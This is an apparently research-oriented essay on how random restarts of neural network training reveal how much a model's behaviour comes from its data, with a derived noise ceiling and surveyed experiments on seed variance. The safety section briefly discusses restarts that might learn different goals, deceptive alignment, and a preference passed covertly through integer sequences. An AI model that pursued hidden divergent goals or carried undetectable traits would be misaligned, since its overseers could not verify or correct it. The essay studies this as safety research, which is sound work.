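# Random restarts as a measure of how far training data fixes a neural network's behaviour

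## Training runs, random seeds and the question being asked

A random restart repeats a neural network's training with the same data and settings but new random starting values for the network's internal numbers. Researchers use restarts to find out how much of a network's behaviour comes from its training data and how much comes from chance in a single training run. If ten restarts all behave alike, the data and settings together probably account for the behaviour. Any differences between the restarts cannot be explained by the data, which was the same for all ten.

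In 2025, for example, GPT-5, Claude and other chatbots would answer that there is a seahorse emoji, although none exists. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* reprints a passage in which the blogger Theia Vogel suggests that the models may have picked this up from the many people in the training data who believe it too, or that it may be a natural guess, since many other sea animals have an emoji. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Vogel also mentions the Mandela effect, in which large numbers of people share the same false memory.

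All of this puts the cause in the data. But a network could also learn a wrong answer by chance, in which case repeating the same training would produce a network that answers correctly. That seems unlikely for the seahorse emoji, because models from different companies make the same mistake. For most strange answers, though, there is only one model and nothing to compare it with, and models from different companies differ in so many ways that comparing them settles little. The clean test is to train the same model again, changing only the random start, and ask it for the emoji.

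### How training works and where chance comes in

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. Before training, a random number generator sets most of the weights, and the network's output is useless. The starting values are random because if all the weights in a layer began at the same value, they would all receive the same corrections, and the parts of the layer would never do different jobs.

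Training corrects the weights a little at a time. For a language model, a program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. At each step, the computer compares the model's predictions on a batch of passages with the tokens that actually follow. It calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is large where the model gave the true next token a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which shows in which direction and how strongly a small change to each weight would move the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, training takes 143,000 steps, each using a batch of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*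 (Izzo, 2026) puts the total at about 300 billion predictions.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, describe training as one operation that the computer repeatedly applies to the starting weights. Besides those weights, they list three sources of chance: the sampling of examples into batches, random alterations to the examples (images are often flipped or cropped), and irregularities in the hardware. A graphics chip, for instance, may add the same numbers in a different order on different occasions, and rounding then gives slightly different sums. If all three stay fixed, the finished network depends only on its starting weights.

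Computers generate their random choices from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same starting weights and the same order of examples, though the seed does not control hardware irregularities. A restart is another training run with a new seed but the same data and recipe. The recipe is everything people choose before training other than the data and seed: the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the settings, and the length of training.

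When restarts agree, it is easy to overlook that the behaviour they share may come from the training recipe rather than the text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company traced much of the habit to a reward signal that it had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality and that happened to score creature metaphors highly. Restarts under the same reward would presumably all have mentioned goblins. Their agreement would have ruled out chance, but it would not have shown that the original text caused the habit.

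By convention, the order of the training examples counts as part of the seed and not the data. This matters because, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, examples that arrive late in training have more influence on the model. One can therefore ask what a document contributes if somebody reshuffles the data and retrains, or what it contributed to one particular finished network, and the answers may differ. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse these two questions. They also observe that anyone who studies a phenomenon across seeds has decided to treat the details of each seed as noise. That decision may be the right one.

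Restarts are better compared by a behaviour measure than by their weights, because very different sets of weights can compute the same thing. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the output unchanged. A behaviour measure is some output that one can read off every restart, such as the probability a model gives to a certain token (usually its logarithm), the answer it picks on a multiple-choice question, or how often it does something over many trials. For the seahorse, one could ask each restart a hundred times whether the emoji exists and count the answers that say it does. Restarts may agree closely on one behaviour measure and poorly on another, so one can say whether they agree only for a specific measure.

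### Statistics of the training data

A statistic of the training data is one or more numbers that one can compute from the examples without training anything. For text, the simplest case is how often one word follows another. For example, one can divide the number of times "salt and" continues with "pepper" by the number of times "salt and" occurs. Izzo uses this ratio for passages of any length, because if a network could represent any function and training brought the loss as low as it could go, the network's predictions would equal these ratios for every passage in the data. The ratio is undefined for a passage that never occurs there.

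For pictures, the equivalent starting point is the average image of a class. Averaging the value of each pixel across every photograph of a goldfish produces a blurred but informative image. When Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a Pekinese dog to match those of the goldfish class, the fur took on a reddish hue. More complicated statistics record how pairs of pixels vary together, then triples, and so on. Text has the same progression, from single words to pairs to longer sequences. Belrose and colleagues prove that the two progressions are mathematically the same kind of thing.

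A data-only explanation predicts a network's behaviour from the training data alone, without examining the trained network. It can be as simple as a word count or far more elaborate. Because restarts share their training data, it makes the same prediction for every restart, so disagreement between restarts limits how well it can predict any one of them.

### Two expectations

*The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, a 2023 blog post by James Betker, argues that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and not by its architecture, settings or optimiser, provided it has enough weights and training time. Betker had been at OpenAI for almost a year and had trained a great many generative models, which he noticed came out alike. He wrote that image generators of quite different designs produce the same images if they are large enough, as do different methods of generation,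 whether the model refines an image out of noise or builds it piece by piece. He does not mention seeds, but if changing the architecture doesn't alter the result, changing the seed shouldn't either. However, Betker relies on impressions and gives no measurements, and two generators can produce images that look the same to a person but differ on some rare input.

There are theoretical reasons to expect restarts to behave alike. A language model learns to match the probabilities of what comes next in a text, and Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, note that models which matched those probabilities perfectly would all converge to the same distribution. They add that in practice this may happen unevenly, or in some contexts not at all. Another reason appears in the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's talk *How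 likely is deceptive alignment?*. Networks have so many weights that training may be able to reach practically any solution that fits the data. If it then settles on the simplest one, the route it took doesn't matter. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that models of different design and size change in much the same way during training, which gives this view some support. But they saw the same pattern across two different bodies of text, so the similarity they describe is general and doesn't show whether two restarts would share a particular odd answer.

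Other writers expect a model's behaviour to depend on the route training takes, which they call path dependence. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar define it as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. They treat it as a cluster of properties that probably go together, only one of which is variance across runs with different seeds.

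One reason small early differences last is that whatever a network learns first can remove the pressure to learn anything else. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs by their ears a little before it has learned much about their fur. Once the ears give the right answers, the loss is low, and the gradient that would have built a fur detector fades. In another run, with the batches in a different order, the network might have learned to use fur first. Hebbar and Hubinger also mention features that need several parts in sequence, none of which is useful by itself, so a network may learn the combination in one run and not in another. Kwok and colleagues draw on the theory of dynamical systems. When a process applies the same operation thousands of times, a tiny difference at the start can grow exponentially, as it does in weather.

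Restarts can behave differently only if the training data leave room for more than one outcome. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that they do, because many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, and some of these solve the problem in different ways and will act differently on new inputs. The case for path dependence also needs chance to decide which solution a run reaches, which the existence of several solutions does not guarantee. In an example from Hubinger's talk, every training picture shows either a blue object of one shape or a red object of another. The data do not settle whether the network should sort by colour or by shape, but according to Hubinger, networks always sort by colour. Restarts would agree in this case because something in the training setup favours colour.

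Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about how much path dependence training has, though in the talk Hubinger leans a little towards low path dependence. One reader who replied to their post would bet on practically none for most current architectures. Another doubted that there is a single answer for all of machine learning, since some training processes may be path dependent and others not. This second view seems more sensible, and the answer probably varies within a single model too. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) similarly asks which parts of a network's final performance come from its starting condition and which parts training erases.

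### Why the answer matters for safety

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a chain of influence in which patterns in the data shape the structures that form inside a network, and those structures determine what it does, including whether it does what people want. Most current methods for making models behave work at the data end of this chain. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good conduct, or they have people compare its answers and train it towards the ones people prefer. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that both methods change the data the model effectively learns from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an attempt to start earlier, by adding documents about well-behaved AI to the text from which a model first learns language.

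If data fix behaviour, developers can inspect the data, edit them, and expect every network trained on them to behave much the same. They may still miss traits that the data carry. Simon Willison (2025) relays a finding in which a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of integers, and a second model with the same base architecture acquired the preference by training on them. A human reader would not have found that preference in the numbers.

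If behaviour depends on the seed, good training data do not guarantee that any particular network will behave well. Two restarts could do equally well in training but act differently in a situation that neither has met, and they might even have learned different goals. Someone would then have to examine each trained network, and ordinary tests might not be enough, because they cover only the situations that the testers thought of. In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, Robert Kirk similarly concludes that when large models are fine-tuned while still far from having learned all they could, one may have to study the inside of the finished model, because knowing the training process is not enough to predict how the model generalises. Hebbar and Hubinger worry that a company copying another's safe training procedure might have to copy it very exactly.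 They also see an advantage, because where early differences persist, the results of a check halfway through training are more likely to hold for the finished model.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers who rely on editing data need to understand the links between data and behaviour much better than anyone does now. They do not claim that editing data is sufficient. They answer the objection that trial and error has worked well so far by pointing to the steam engine, which engineers built by tinkering until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary.

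Reinforcement learning complicates the idea of "the same data", because a model that acts and receives rewards produces part of what it learns from. The goblins spread partly in this way, since OpenAI found many of them in the model-written examples it used for later fine-tuning. A restart would soon be learning from different examples, because a different network would have written them. The comparison is cleanest for the first stage of a language model's training, where the text exists before the run begins and every restart can use exactly the same text.

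## Why a retrained network limits what the data can explain

Suppose three restarts of a language model, all trained on the same text, give "pepper" a probability of 60%, 70% and 80% after the words "salt and". Someone who knows the training text perfectly, but doesn't know which of the three networks they are predicting, has to make the same prediction for all of them. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 70%. It misses by 10, 0 and 10 points, so its average squared error is about 67. A prediction of 75% averages about 92, and the extra 25 is the square of the 5-point gap between 75 and 70. Studying the text more closely can remove the extra 25, but the 67 remains because it comes from differences between the restarts.

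### The error that remains

Let f_s(x) be the behaviour measure on input x in the network trained with seed s. The mean run, μ(x), is the average of f_s(x) over all possible seeds. The seed variance, σ²(x), is the average squared distance between f_s(x) and μ(x). If the three restarts above were the only possible ones, μ would be 70 and σ² about 67.

Now let g(x) be any prediction that is blind to the seed, meaning that it stays the same whichever seed produced the network. Its miss on one run has two parts:

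f_s(x) − g(x) = (f_s(x) − μ(x)) + (μ(x) − g(x))

Squaring this gives the square of each part, plus twice their product. The second part is the same for every seed, and the first part averages to zero over seeds, so the product averages to zero too. What remains is

average squared error = (μ(x) − g(x))² + σ²(x)

A better explanation reduces the first term, but no prediction made without knowing the seed can reduce the second. The argument doesn't depend on any property of neural networks or on how g was derived, so σ²(x) is the same whether the prediction comes from a word count or a complete theory of deep learning.

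### From an error to a ceiling

An error of 67 means little without a sense of how much the behaviour varies in the first place. Some of that variation comes from the inputs: "pepper" is likely after "salt and" and very unlikely after "she parked the". Write Var(μ) for how much the mean run varies from input to input, and E[σ²] for the seed variance averaged over inputs. The total variance, across inputs and restarts together, is Var(μ) + E[σ²]. The share of variance that a prediction explains is one minus its average squared error divided by this total. Since the error cannot fall below E[σ²], the share cannot rise above

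ρ = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + E[σ²])

The ceiling on what the data can explain is ρ = 1 / (1 + E[σ²]/Var(μ)), where E[σ²] is the variance due to chance and Var(μ) is the variance due to the data. When the two are equal, the ceiling is one half. Neuroscientists have long used the same idea, which they call the noise ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that no model can predict the part of a brain recording that changes when the same stimulus is repeated.

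Nobody can observe the mean run directly, but two restarts are enough to estimate ρ. Their chance deviations from μ are independent, so their covariance across inputs is Var(μ). Each run's variance across inputs is, on average, Var(μ) + E[σ²]. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation between the two runs, which is about ρ. This assumes that no run is offset from the others by a constant. If one restart gave every token a slightly higher log-probability, the difference would add to the seed variance measured by squared error but would not affect the correlation, so the correlation would be higher than ρ.

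Many studies score predictions by correlation instead of explained variance, which changes the limit to √ρ. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives this limit. A seed-blind prediction g is unrelated to a run's chance deviations, so it can correlate with the run only through μ. The covariance between g and μ is at most the product of their standard deviations, and it reaches that maximum when g is μ, or μ rescaled and shifted. Dividing the maximum by the standard deviations of g and of the run gives √ρ.

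### One run as a guide to another

A word count can predict a network's behaviour more closely than a second restart does, because the second restart has chance deviations of its own. When the second restart is used to predict the first run, the average squared error is 2σ², with each run's chance deviations contributing σ². The mean run predicts the first run with an average squared error of only σ². For the average of k other restarts, the error is σ²(1 + 1/k), which lies between the two.

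If ρ = 0.81 and the total variance is 1, the seed variance is 0.19. A second run then has an error of 0.38, and the average of four other runs has an error of about 0.24.

| Prediction for a new run | Correlation with that run | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| One other run | 0.81 | 62% |
| Average of four other runs | 0.87 | 76% |
| Mean run (the ceiling) | 0.90 | 81% |

The 62% figure uses the second run's raw values. Extreme values are partly due to chance, so multiplying each value's distance from the average by 0.81 raises the figure to about 66%, the square of 0.81. When ρ is below one half, guessing the overall average every time gives a smaller error than using the second run's raw values.

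In *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, van Bree and colleagues (2025) warn of a closely related mistake. Researchers split repeated measurements into two halves, correlate the halves, and treat the result as the highest correlation a model could reach, when it is the highest share of variance a model could explain. This makes the ceiling too low and models look too good. Based on a systematic review of the literature, they suggest that this misreading is the most common interpretation. In the example, an explanation that correlates with a run at 0.80 would look almost perfect beside a supposed limit of 0.81. But it explains 64% of the variance where 81% is possible, or about four fifths of what it could.

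A prediction sometimes correlates better with a measurement than a repeat of that measurement does. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) split a survey's respondents into two random halves 1,000 times and compared how the halves ranked the questions on several quantities. For the quantity concerning ideology, the halves correlated at only 0.35. A language model fine-tuned on data from two years earlier correlated with a half at 0.47, which is possible because its prediction contains no sampling noise. The model was still below the limit, which is the square root of 0.35, or about 0.59.

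Noise on both sides of a comparison lowers the limit further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) studies networks that predict how authentic people will judge an image to be. The researchers trained each network ten times and measured its reliability as the average correlation over all 45 pairs of runs. Because the human ratings are noisy too, they put the highest observable correlation between network and people at roughly the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both sides are restarts of one network, that rule gives √(ρ × ρ) = ρ, the correlation between two runs.

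Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, applied the ceiling to eighteen versions of two small language models, which various groups had trained further to solve mathematics problems. Duan measured how much each version had improved on competition problems that its base model rarely solved. The groups used different methods, so these runs are not restarts, but the same arithmetic applies to any set of runs with a shared component. For one base model, the improvements in one run correlated with those in a new run at 0.54. Averaging the improvements over two, four and seven runs raised the correlation with a new run to 0.62, 0.66 and 0.67. The formula for averages predicts 0.62, 0.67 and 0.69 from the single-run correlation, which is close, considering that some of the runs were related to each other.

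In Duan's figures, the ceiling on prediction also depends heavily on whether the target is a single run or an average of several. For the other base model, the component common to eight independent runs made up only 36% of the variance in any one of them. Averaging the eight cancelled much of the rest, so the ceiling for predicting that average was a correlation of 0.90, or about 81% of the variance, but this ceiling does not apply to a single network.

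### Chosen answers

When the measured behaviour is a choice among answers, such as A, B, C or D, squared error makes no sense. The natural score is the share of questions on which the prediction matches the run. For each question, a prediction made without knowing the seed does best by naming the most common answer across all possible restarts. It is then right with probability p, the fraction of restarts that give that answer.

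Let p be the fraction of restarts that give the most common answer to a question. The probability that two restarts agree is the sum of the squared fractions for all the answers. This sum is at least p², which is one of its terms, and at most p, because no fraction is larger than p and the fractions add up to one. So p lies between the probability of agreement and its square root, and the same holds after averaging over questions. The average of p is the ceiling on how accurately the training data can predict a network's answers. If A is the average pairwise agreement, this ceiling lies between A and √A. For example, if two restarts give the same answer 79% of the time, the ceiling is between 79% and 89%.

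How accurately anyone can predict a restart's answers depends on how the disagreement between restarts is spread. Suppose the restarts are unanimous on 58% of the questions and split evenly between two answers on the other 42%. Two restarts then agree 79% of the time. The best prediction is also right 79% of the time, because it can be right only half the time on the split questions. If instead, on every question, 89% of restarts give the same answer and the rest scatter over many different answers, two restarts still agree about 79% of the time, but the best prediction is right 89% of the time.

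Cover and Hart proved a version of this inequality in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967), for a program that gives a new case the label of the most similar known case. With very large samples, the copied label is like a second random draw, and the program's error rate is at most twice the lowest possible rate.

An explanation may also give a probability for each answer instead of a single answer. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, discuss this case for human behaviour, which varies even when the input stays the same. A model's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what people did, cannot on average exceed the negative entropy of the behaviour. If restarts split evenly between two answers, even the best forecast, 50:50, has a log-likelihood of −1 bit per question.

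### Distances and probability distributions

The variational distance, used in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024), can measure how far apart two language models' full lists of next-token probabilities are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two runs is at most the distance from the first run to the prediction g plus the distance from g to the second. Averaging over pairs of runs shows that the average distance from g to a run is at least half the average distance between runs.

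*On the Cover-Hart Inequality* (Gneiting, 2012) describes the result as a game in which Bob predicts from one past draw and Alice from as many as she likes. Under any true distance, and under squared error, Alice can at best halve Bob's average loss. With squared error she halves it exactly, as 2σ² and σ² showed. With a true distance she may gain nothing. For example, if half the restarts give "yes" a probability of 90% and half give it 10%, with "no" taking the rest, two random restarts are 0.4 apart on average, counting the pairs that match. The bound says that any prediction misses by at least 0.2 on average, but in fact every prediction misses by at least 0.4 on average.

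Researchers who study language models more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is not a true distance. To compute it from a run to a prediction, one takes the logarithm of the run's probability for each token divided by the predicted probability, and averages these logarithms using the run's probabilities as weights. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, proves that the split into two terms carries over to a whole family of measures that includes both squared error and KL:

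average KL from run to g = KL from the average distribution to g + average KL from run to the average distribution

Only the first term depends on g, and it is zero when g is the average distribution, which gives each token its mean probability across the restarts. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* shows that this average is the best prediction for every measure in the family.

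The direction of the KL divergence matters. According to *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022), the central prediction averages log-probabilities when KL is measured from prediction to run. If one restart gives "yes" 90% and another gives it 50%, the central prediction is 75% in this direction and 70% when KL is measured from run to prediction.

The halving rule fails for KL. In the example with 90% and 10%, the best prediction is 50%, and the average KL from the runs to it is 0.53 bits. The average KL between two random restarts is 1.27 bits, and half of that is 0.63, which is too high. Fehlauer and colleagues measured KL between restarts. Their measure can never be smaller than the error of the best seed-blind prediction, but neither it nor half of it equals that error. To find the error, one has to average the runs' distributions and compute the average KL from the runs to the result.

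### When the bound applies

All of these limits apply to averages over runs. A fixed prediction may, by luck, be close enough to one network to beat the ceiling on it. Testing on more inputs doesn't necessarily remove the luck, because a run's deviations tend to be correlated across inputs. A network that relies on ears where most restarts rely on fur will differ from the mean run on every photograph in which the two conflict, so ten thousand such photographs are far from ten thousand independent trials.

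The ceiling depends on the behaviour measure because agreement does. Fehlauer and colleagues give the example of two models that use only overall word frequencies and differ only in temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Their log-probabilities would correlate almost perfectly even though their distributions differ. Conversely, the log-probabilities of two untrained models have a correlation near zero even though both models give every token almost the same probability.

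The ceiling also depends on the choice of inputs, because Var(μ) is the variance across the inputs the researcher picked. If the seed variance is 0.19 and a varied set of questions has a Var(μ) of 0.81, the ceiling is 0.81. If a set of similar questions has a Var(μ) of only 0.19, the ceiling drops to 0.50, even though the seed variance is the same.

Researchers must also vary every source of randomness they mean to include. *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (2022) shows that holding one source fixed underestimates the total variance. Nguyen's five runs, for instance, differed only in the order of their training data, so a ceiling from such runs would probably be too high for a network that also had new starting weights.

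The most important requirement in practice is that the explanation be made without using the run it predicts. It can use other restarts, because their seeds carry no information about this run's seed. But it is easy to include the run itself by mistake. One common method in neuroscience, which Maier and colleagues describe, correlates each recording with an average that includes that recording. With five runs and ρ = 0.81, this would give a correlation of 0.92, above the 0.90 that the best seed-blind prediction can reach.

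Choosing among explanations after looking at the network is a less visible way of using information about the seed. If half of all restarts answer A to a question and half answer B, no prediction made without information about the seed can be right more than half the time. But someone with two rules, one that always predicts A and one that always predicts B, can be right every time by choosing between them after seeing the network's answer.

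Nguyen's best-known result comes from a language model trained on simple children's stories. Nguyen drew up 378 rules, each of which predicts the next token by counting what followed similar words in the training text. For every token, a program picked the rule whose prediction came closest to the network's. The chosen rule's top prediction matched the network's on 78% of tokens. A single rule fixed in advance, which looks up the longest matching passage of at most seven tokens, matched on 57%. Some of the difference must be real, because a richer set of rules can capture more of the language. But the program used the network's own predictions to choose the rules, so the 78% is not a seed-blind score and may exceed the ceiling. Nguyen calls the matches descriptions, not explanations, because the method gives no way to tell beforehand which rule will apply. In a separate analysis, Nguyen held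 each rule fixed across five runs, and noted that no single rule independent of the model can approximate predictions that vary a lot between runs.

The more closely such a choice follows the noise, the more it can distort a score. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) bounds this bias by the mutual information between the choice and the noisy results, which is how many bits one reveals about the other. A choice made without regard to the results adds no bias. Picking one of 378 rules once for a whole test can convey at most about 8.6 bits, while picking again at every token can convey up to that much each time.

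### Why the ceiling is generous to the data

Restarts may agree because they share a recipe, as with the goblins. This agreement also raises the ceiling, so ρ limits what the data and recipe can explain together. Treating the recipe as another random choice moves the variance between recipes from the numerator into the noise, which gives a lower ceiling for the data alone. Measuring how much lower requires changing the recipe while keeping the data fixed.

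In Duan's experiments with two base models, runs that started from the same model agreed mostly because of that shared start rather than the test problems. On 152 problems that both models sometimes solved, the ceiling for predicting the average improvement was about 0.90 within each model's own set of runs, but the average improvements for the two models correlated at only 0.25. Someone who had seen only one set of runs might easily have concluded that some problems are easier to learn than others.

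The ceiling may also be hard to reach, even where the data do fix the behaviour. The mean run is the best possible prediction, but training more networks may be the only sure way to approximate it, and a simple statistic of the data can fall far short. Duan tried several signals available before training, such as how often the base model already solved a problem and the probability it assigned to a correct solution. At best, they captured 30% of the explainable variance for one base model and 24% for the other.

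## What restarts change and what they share

A new seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, and usually the random flips and crops used to augment images. Some recipes also use dropout, which switches off parts of the network at each step, and the seed determines which parts. Researchers can give each source of randomness its own seed and change one at a time.

### Changing one source at a time

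In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained 100 networks that differed only in the seed for their starting weights, then measured how much the finished networks varied. They did the same for the order of the examples and for augmentation. Hardware rounding has no seed, so the only control is to switch the graphics chip's software to a slower mode that always does its sums in the same order.

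Suppose a researcher varies the starting weights but gives every run the same order of examples. If a misleading document comes near the end, all the networks may repeat its error. The researcher would attribute this agreement to the data, although a different order might have removed the error.

To see how large this mistake can be, write a run's output on an input as

f = μ + a + b + c

Here μ is the mean run, a is the average effect of the run's starting weights, b is the average effect of its order, and c is the additional effect of that particular combination of weights and order. Their variances are V, A, B and C. When both weights and order vary, the ceiling is V/(V + A + B + C). When all runs share one order, b is the same in each of them and is counted as part of the mean run, so the apparent ceiling is (V + B)/(V + A + B + C). If V is 0.7 and the others are 0.1 each, fixing the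 order raises the apparent ceiling from 0.70 to 0.80.

| What differs between runs | What the variation measures | What else their agreement includes, besides data and recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware rounding only | Variation that no seed controls | Effects of one set of starting weights and one order |
| Starting weights only | Effect of the weights, given one order | Effects of that order |
| Order only | Effect of the order, given one set of weights | Effects of those weights |
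| Everything | Total variation from chance | Nothing |
| Every combination of several weight seeds and several orders | Weights, order and their combination separately | Nothing, given enough seeds of each kind |

The same algebra shows how to check whether fixing the order does any harm. Runs that share an order should correlate more closely than runs that share nothing, and the gap is B as a share of the total variance. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The correlation was 0.872 between runs that differed only in their starting weights and 0.871 between runs that differed in everything. These are rank correlations, so the algebra holds only roughly. Both kinds of pair disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. Sharing an order made two networks no more alike, so nearly all the variance was in c. The result was similar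 for a small language model, with 17.3% disagreement when only the weights differed and 17.4% when everything did.

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) ran every combination of a set of weight seeds and a set of order seeds, the fullest design in the table. Only the last layer started from random weights, since the rest of the network was already trained. On one task, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.058 and 0.059 for the two kinds of seed separately and 0.061 overall. If the two effects had been additive, the overall figure would have been about 0.083. Here too, the effect of an order depended mostly on the weights it was combined with.

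*FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) compared training trajectories and found that changing the starting weights or the augmentation had very little impact when the batch order stayed the same, which is hard to reconcile with the 10.7% disagreement. The results in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) support Summers and Dinneen, since fixing the batch order alone did not seem to reduce disagreement between runs, while fixing both the order and the starting weights did.

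There is less evidence on the pretraining of language models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) uses runs from PolyPythias, a public set of repeated Pythia trainings, including three with only the starting weights changed and three with only the data order changed. It scores a training example by how far its update moved the weights towards their final values. Across runs, literature tended to score higher early in training, and science and technology later. This pattern was highly consistent when only the weights changed and varied somewhat more when the order changed. Part of the extra variation may come from the sampling, because the examples came from the data each run was training on at the time, which depends on the order. The score also measures movement of the weights, which may not track the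 models' outputs.

Nobody knows in advance how large B is for a new model, so the safest design varies everything except the training data. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) gives similar advice for comparing training methods, but it also recommends randomising which examples go into the training set. A restart experiment has to keep those examples fixed so that every run uses the same data.

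### How a tiny change becomes a different network

Surprisingly, sources of variation as different as new starting weights and rounding errors have the same effect. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, rounding errors alone produced 10.5% disagreement. They attribute this to instability, meaning that training amplifies almost any difference until the networks are about as different as they will get. To test this, they trained the network twice, changing only one first-layer weight between runs by the smallest amount the computer could represent. Such a change would turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%, but both finished at about 90%. Repeating this with many different weights produced roughly as much variation in performance as any other source. *On the Variance of Neural Network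 Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found a slightly weaker effect in short runs, with 7.0–7.5% disagreement after a change to one weight and about 8.5% between fully different seeds.

This explains why the effects of the separate sources of variation don't sum. If altering a single digit already produces most of the difference seen between unrelated restarts, new starting weights and a new data order can add little more.

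In their "Butterfly Effect" experiments, Kwok and colleagues show when in training this happens. They train a network up to time t, make two copies, and slightly perturb the weights of one. They then train both copies with the same batches, augmentation and deterministic arithmetic, so any difference at the end must come from the perturbation. Ordinary restarts also receive different batches throughout, so they should on average differ by at least as much.

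They compared the finished networks in four ways. The simplest is the distance between the two sets of weights. The main measure is the loss barrier. To find it, one blends the weights of the two networks in every proportion α and looks for the point where the blend's loss is furthest above the average of the two networks' own losses, weighted in the same proportion:

barrier = max over α of [ ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′) ]

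In this formula, θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights and ℓ is the loss on the training data. The networks lie in the same valley of the loss if the barrier is zero, while a large barrier means training has taken them to different valleys. Reordering the neurons can make identical networks look different, so the third measure is the barrier after a program has matched the neurons as well as it can. The fourth compares the numbers the two networks compute in a late layer for the same images.

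Kwok and colleagues perturbed a 20-layer image network at the start of training. A perturbation of 0.01% of the size of the starting weights produced a large barrier, and so did changing a single weight. When they applied the same perturbations 0.5% of the way through training, the barriers were much smaller. Halfway through, only a perturbation of about 10% of the size of the starting weights had any effect on the barrier. Matching up the neurons did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions, though a better matching program might have found a similarity this one missed. Averaging the predictions of two copies also helped more when their late layers differed more, as one would expect if the copies made different mistakes.

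The comparison with weather is only partly right, because neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially during training. Kwok and colleagues do not know what drives the growth instead. Larger batches, a slower build-up of the learning rate (the size of each correction) and a wide, shallow network all made training more stable. Combining a wide network with a slow build-up helped further but did not remove the barriers.

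Two runs that share an early phase may still end up different. Summers and Dinneen kept 100 runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and then let them vary randomly, and the final accuracies varied nearly as much as if the runs had differed from the start. This seems to contradict the finding about timing, but Kwok and colleagues perturb a network only once, while Summers and Dinneen let the runs differ at every step after the shared phase. A network that has settled enough to absorb one small perturbation may still drift under thousands of them. The experiments also use different measures, and two networks in the same valley can still give different answers on individual images.

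### Running the same seed twice

If rounding errors can do as much as a new seed, training a network twice with the same seed may not produce the same network. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, tested this by running each experiment under four conditions. They varied the seed on ordinary hardware, varied the seed on hardware forced to be deterministic, fixed the seed on ordinary hardware, and, as a control, fixed the seed on deterministic hardware. For a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, runs with the same seed on ordinary hardware disagreed on 14.68% of test images. Runs with different seeds on deterministic hardware disagreed on 14.89%. Letting both vary made the disagreement little or no larger. Average accuracy was about 76.6% in all three conditions, so comparing accuracy alone would not have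 revealed that the runs disagreed.

Rounding had less effect in some of the other networks, and the amount of variation depended on the network's design. The standard deviation of a small network's accuracy across runs fell from 0.86 to 0.30 percentage points when Zhuang and colleagues added batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the numbers passing through a layer.

Running a chip in deterministic mode slows it down. Across ten well-known networks on one type of chip, this mode took between 101% and 185% of the normal computing time, and in the worst case it took 746%, for a test network on an older chip. Google's TPU chips are deterministic by design, but they still add numbers in the order the examples arrive. Zhuang and colleagues trained ten networks on a TPU with the entire training set in every batch, so that mathematically the order of the examples could make no difference,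 but the networks still made different predictions.

For networks like these, a rerun on ordinary hardware is effectively a restart, even with the same seed. The data, the recipe and the seed together do not determine the network, so a ceiling for single networks has to allow for noise from rounding. Zhuang and colleagues did not test training spread over many machines, which is how companies train large language models.

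### What survives of the starting weights

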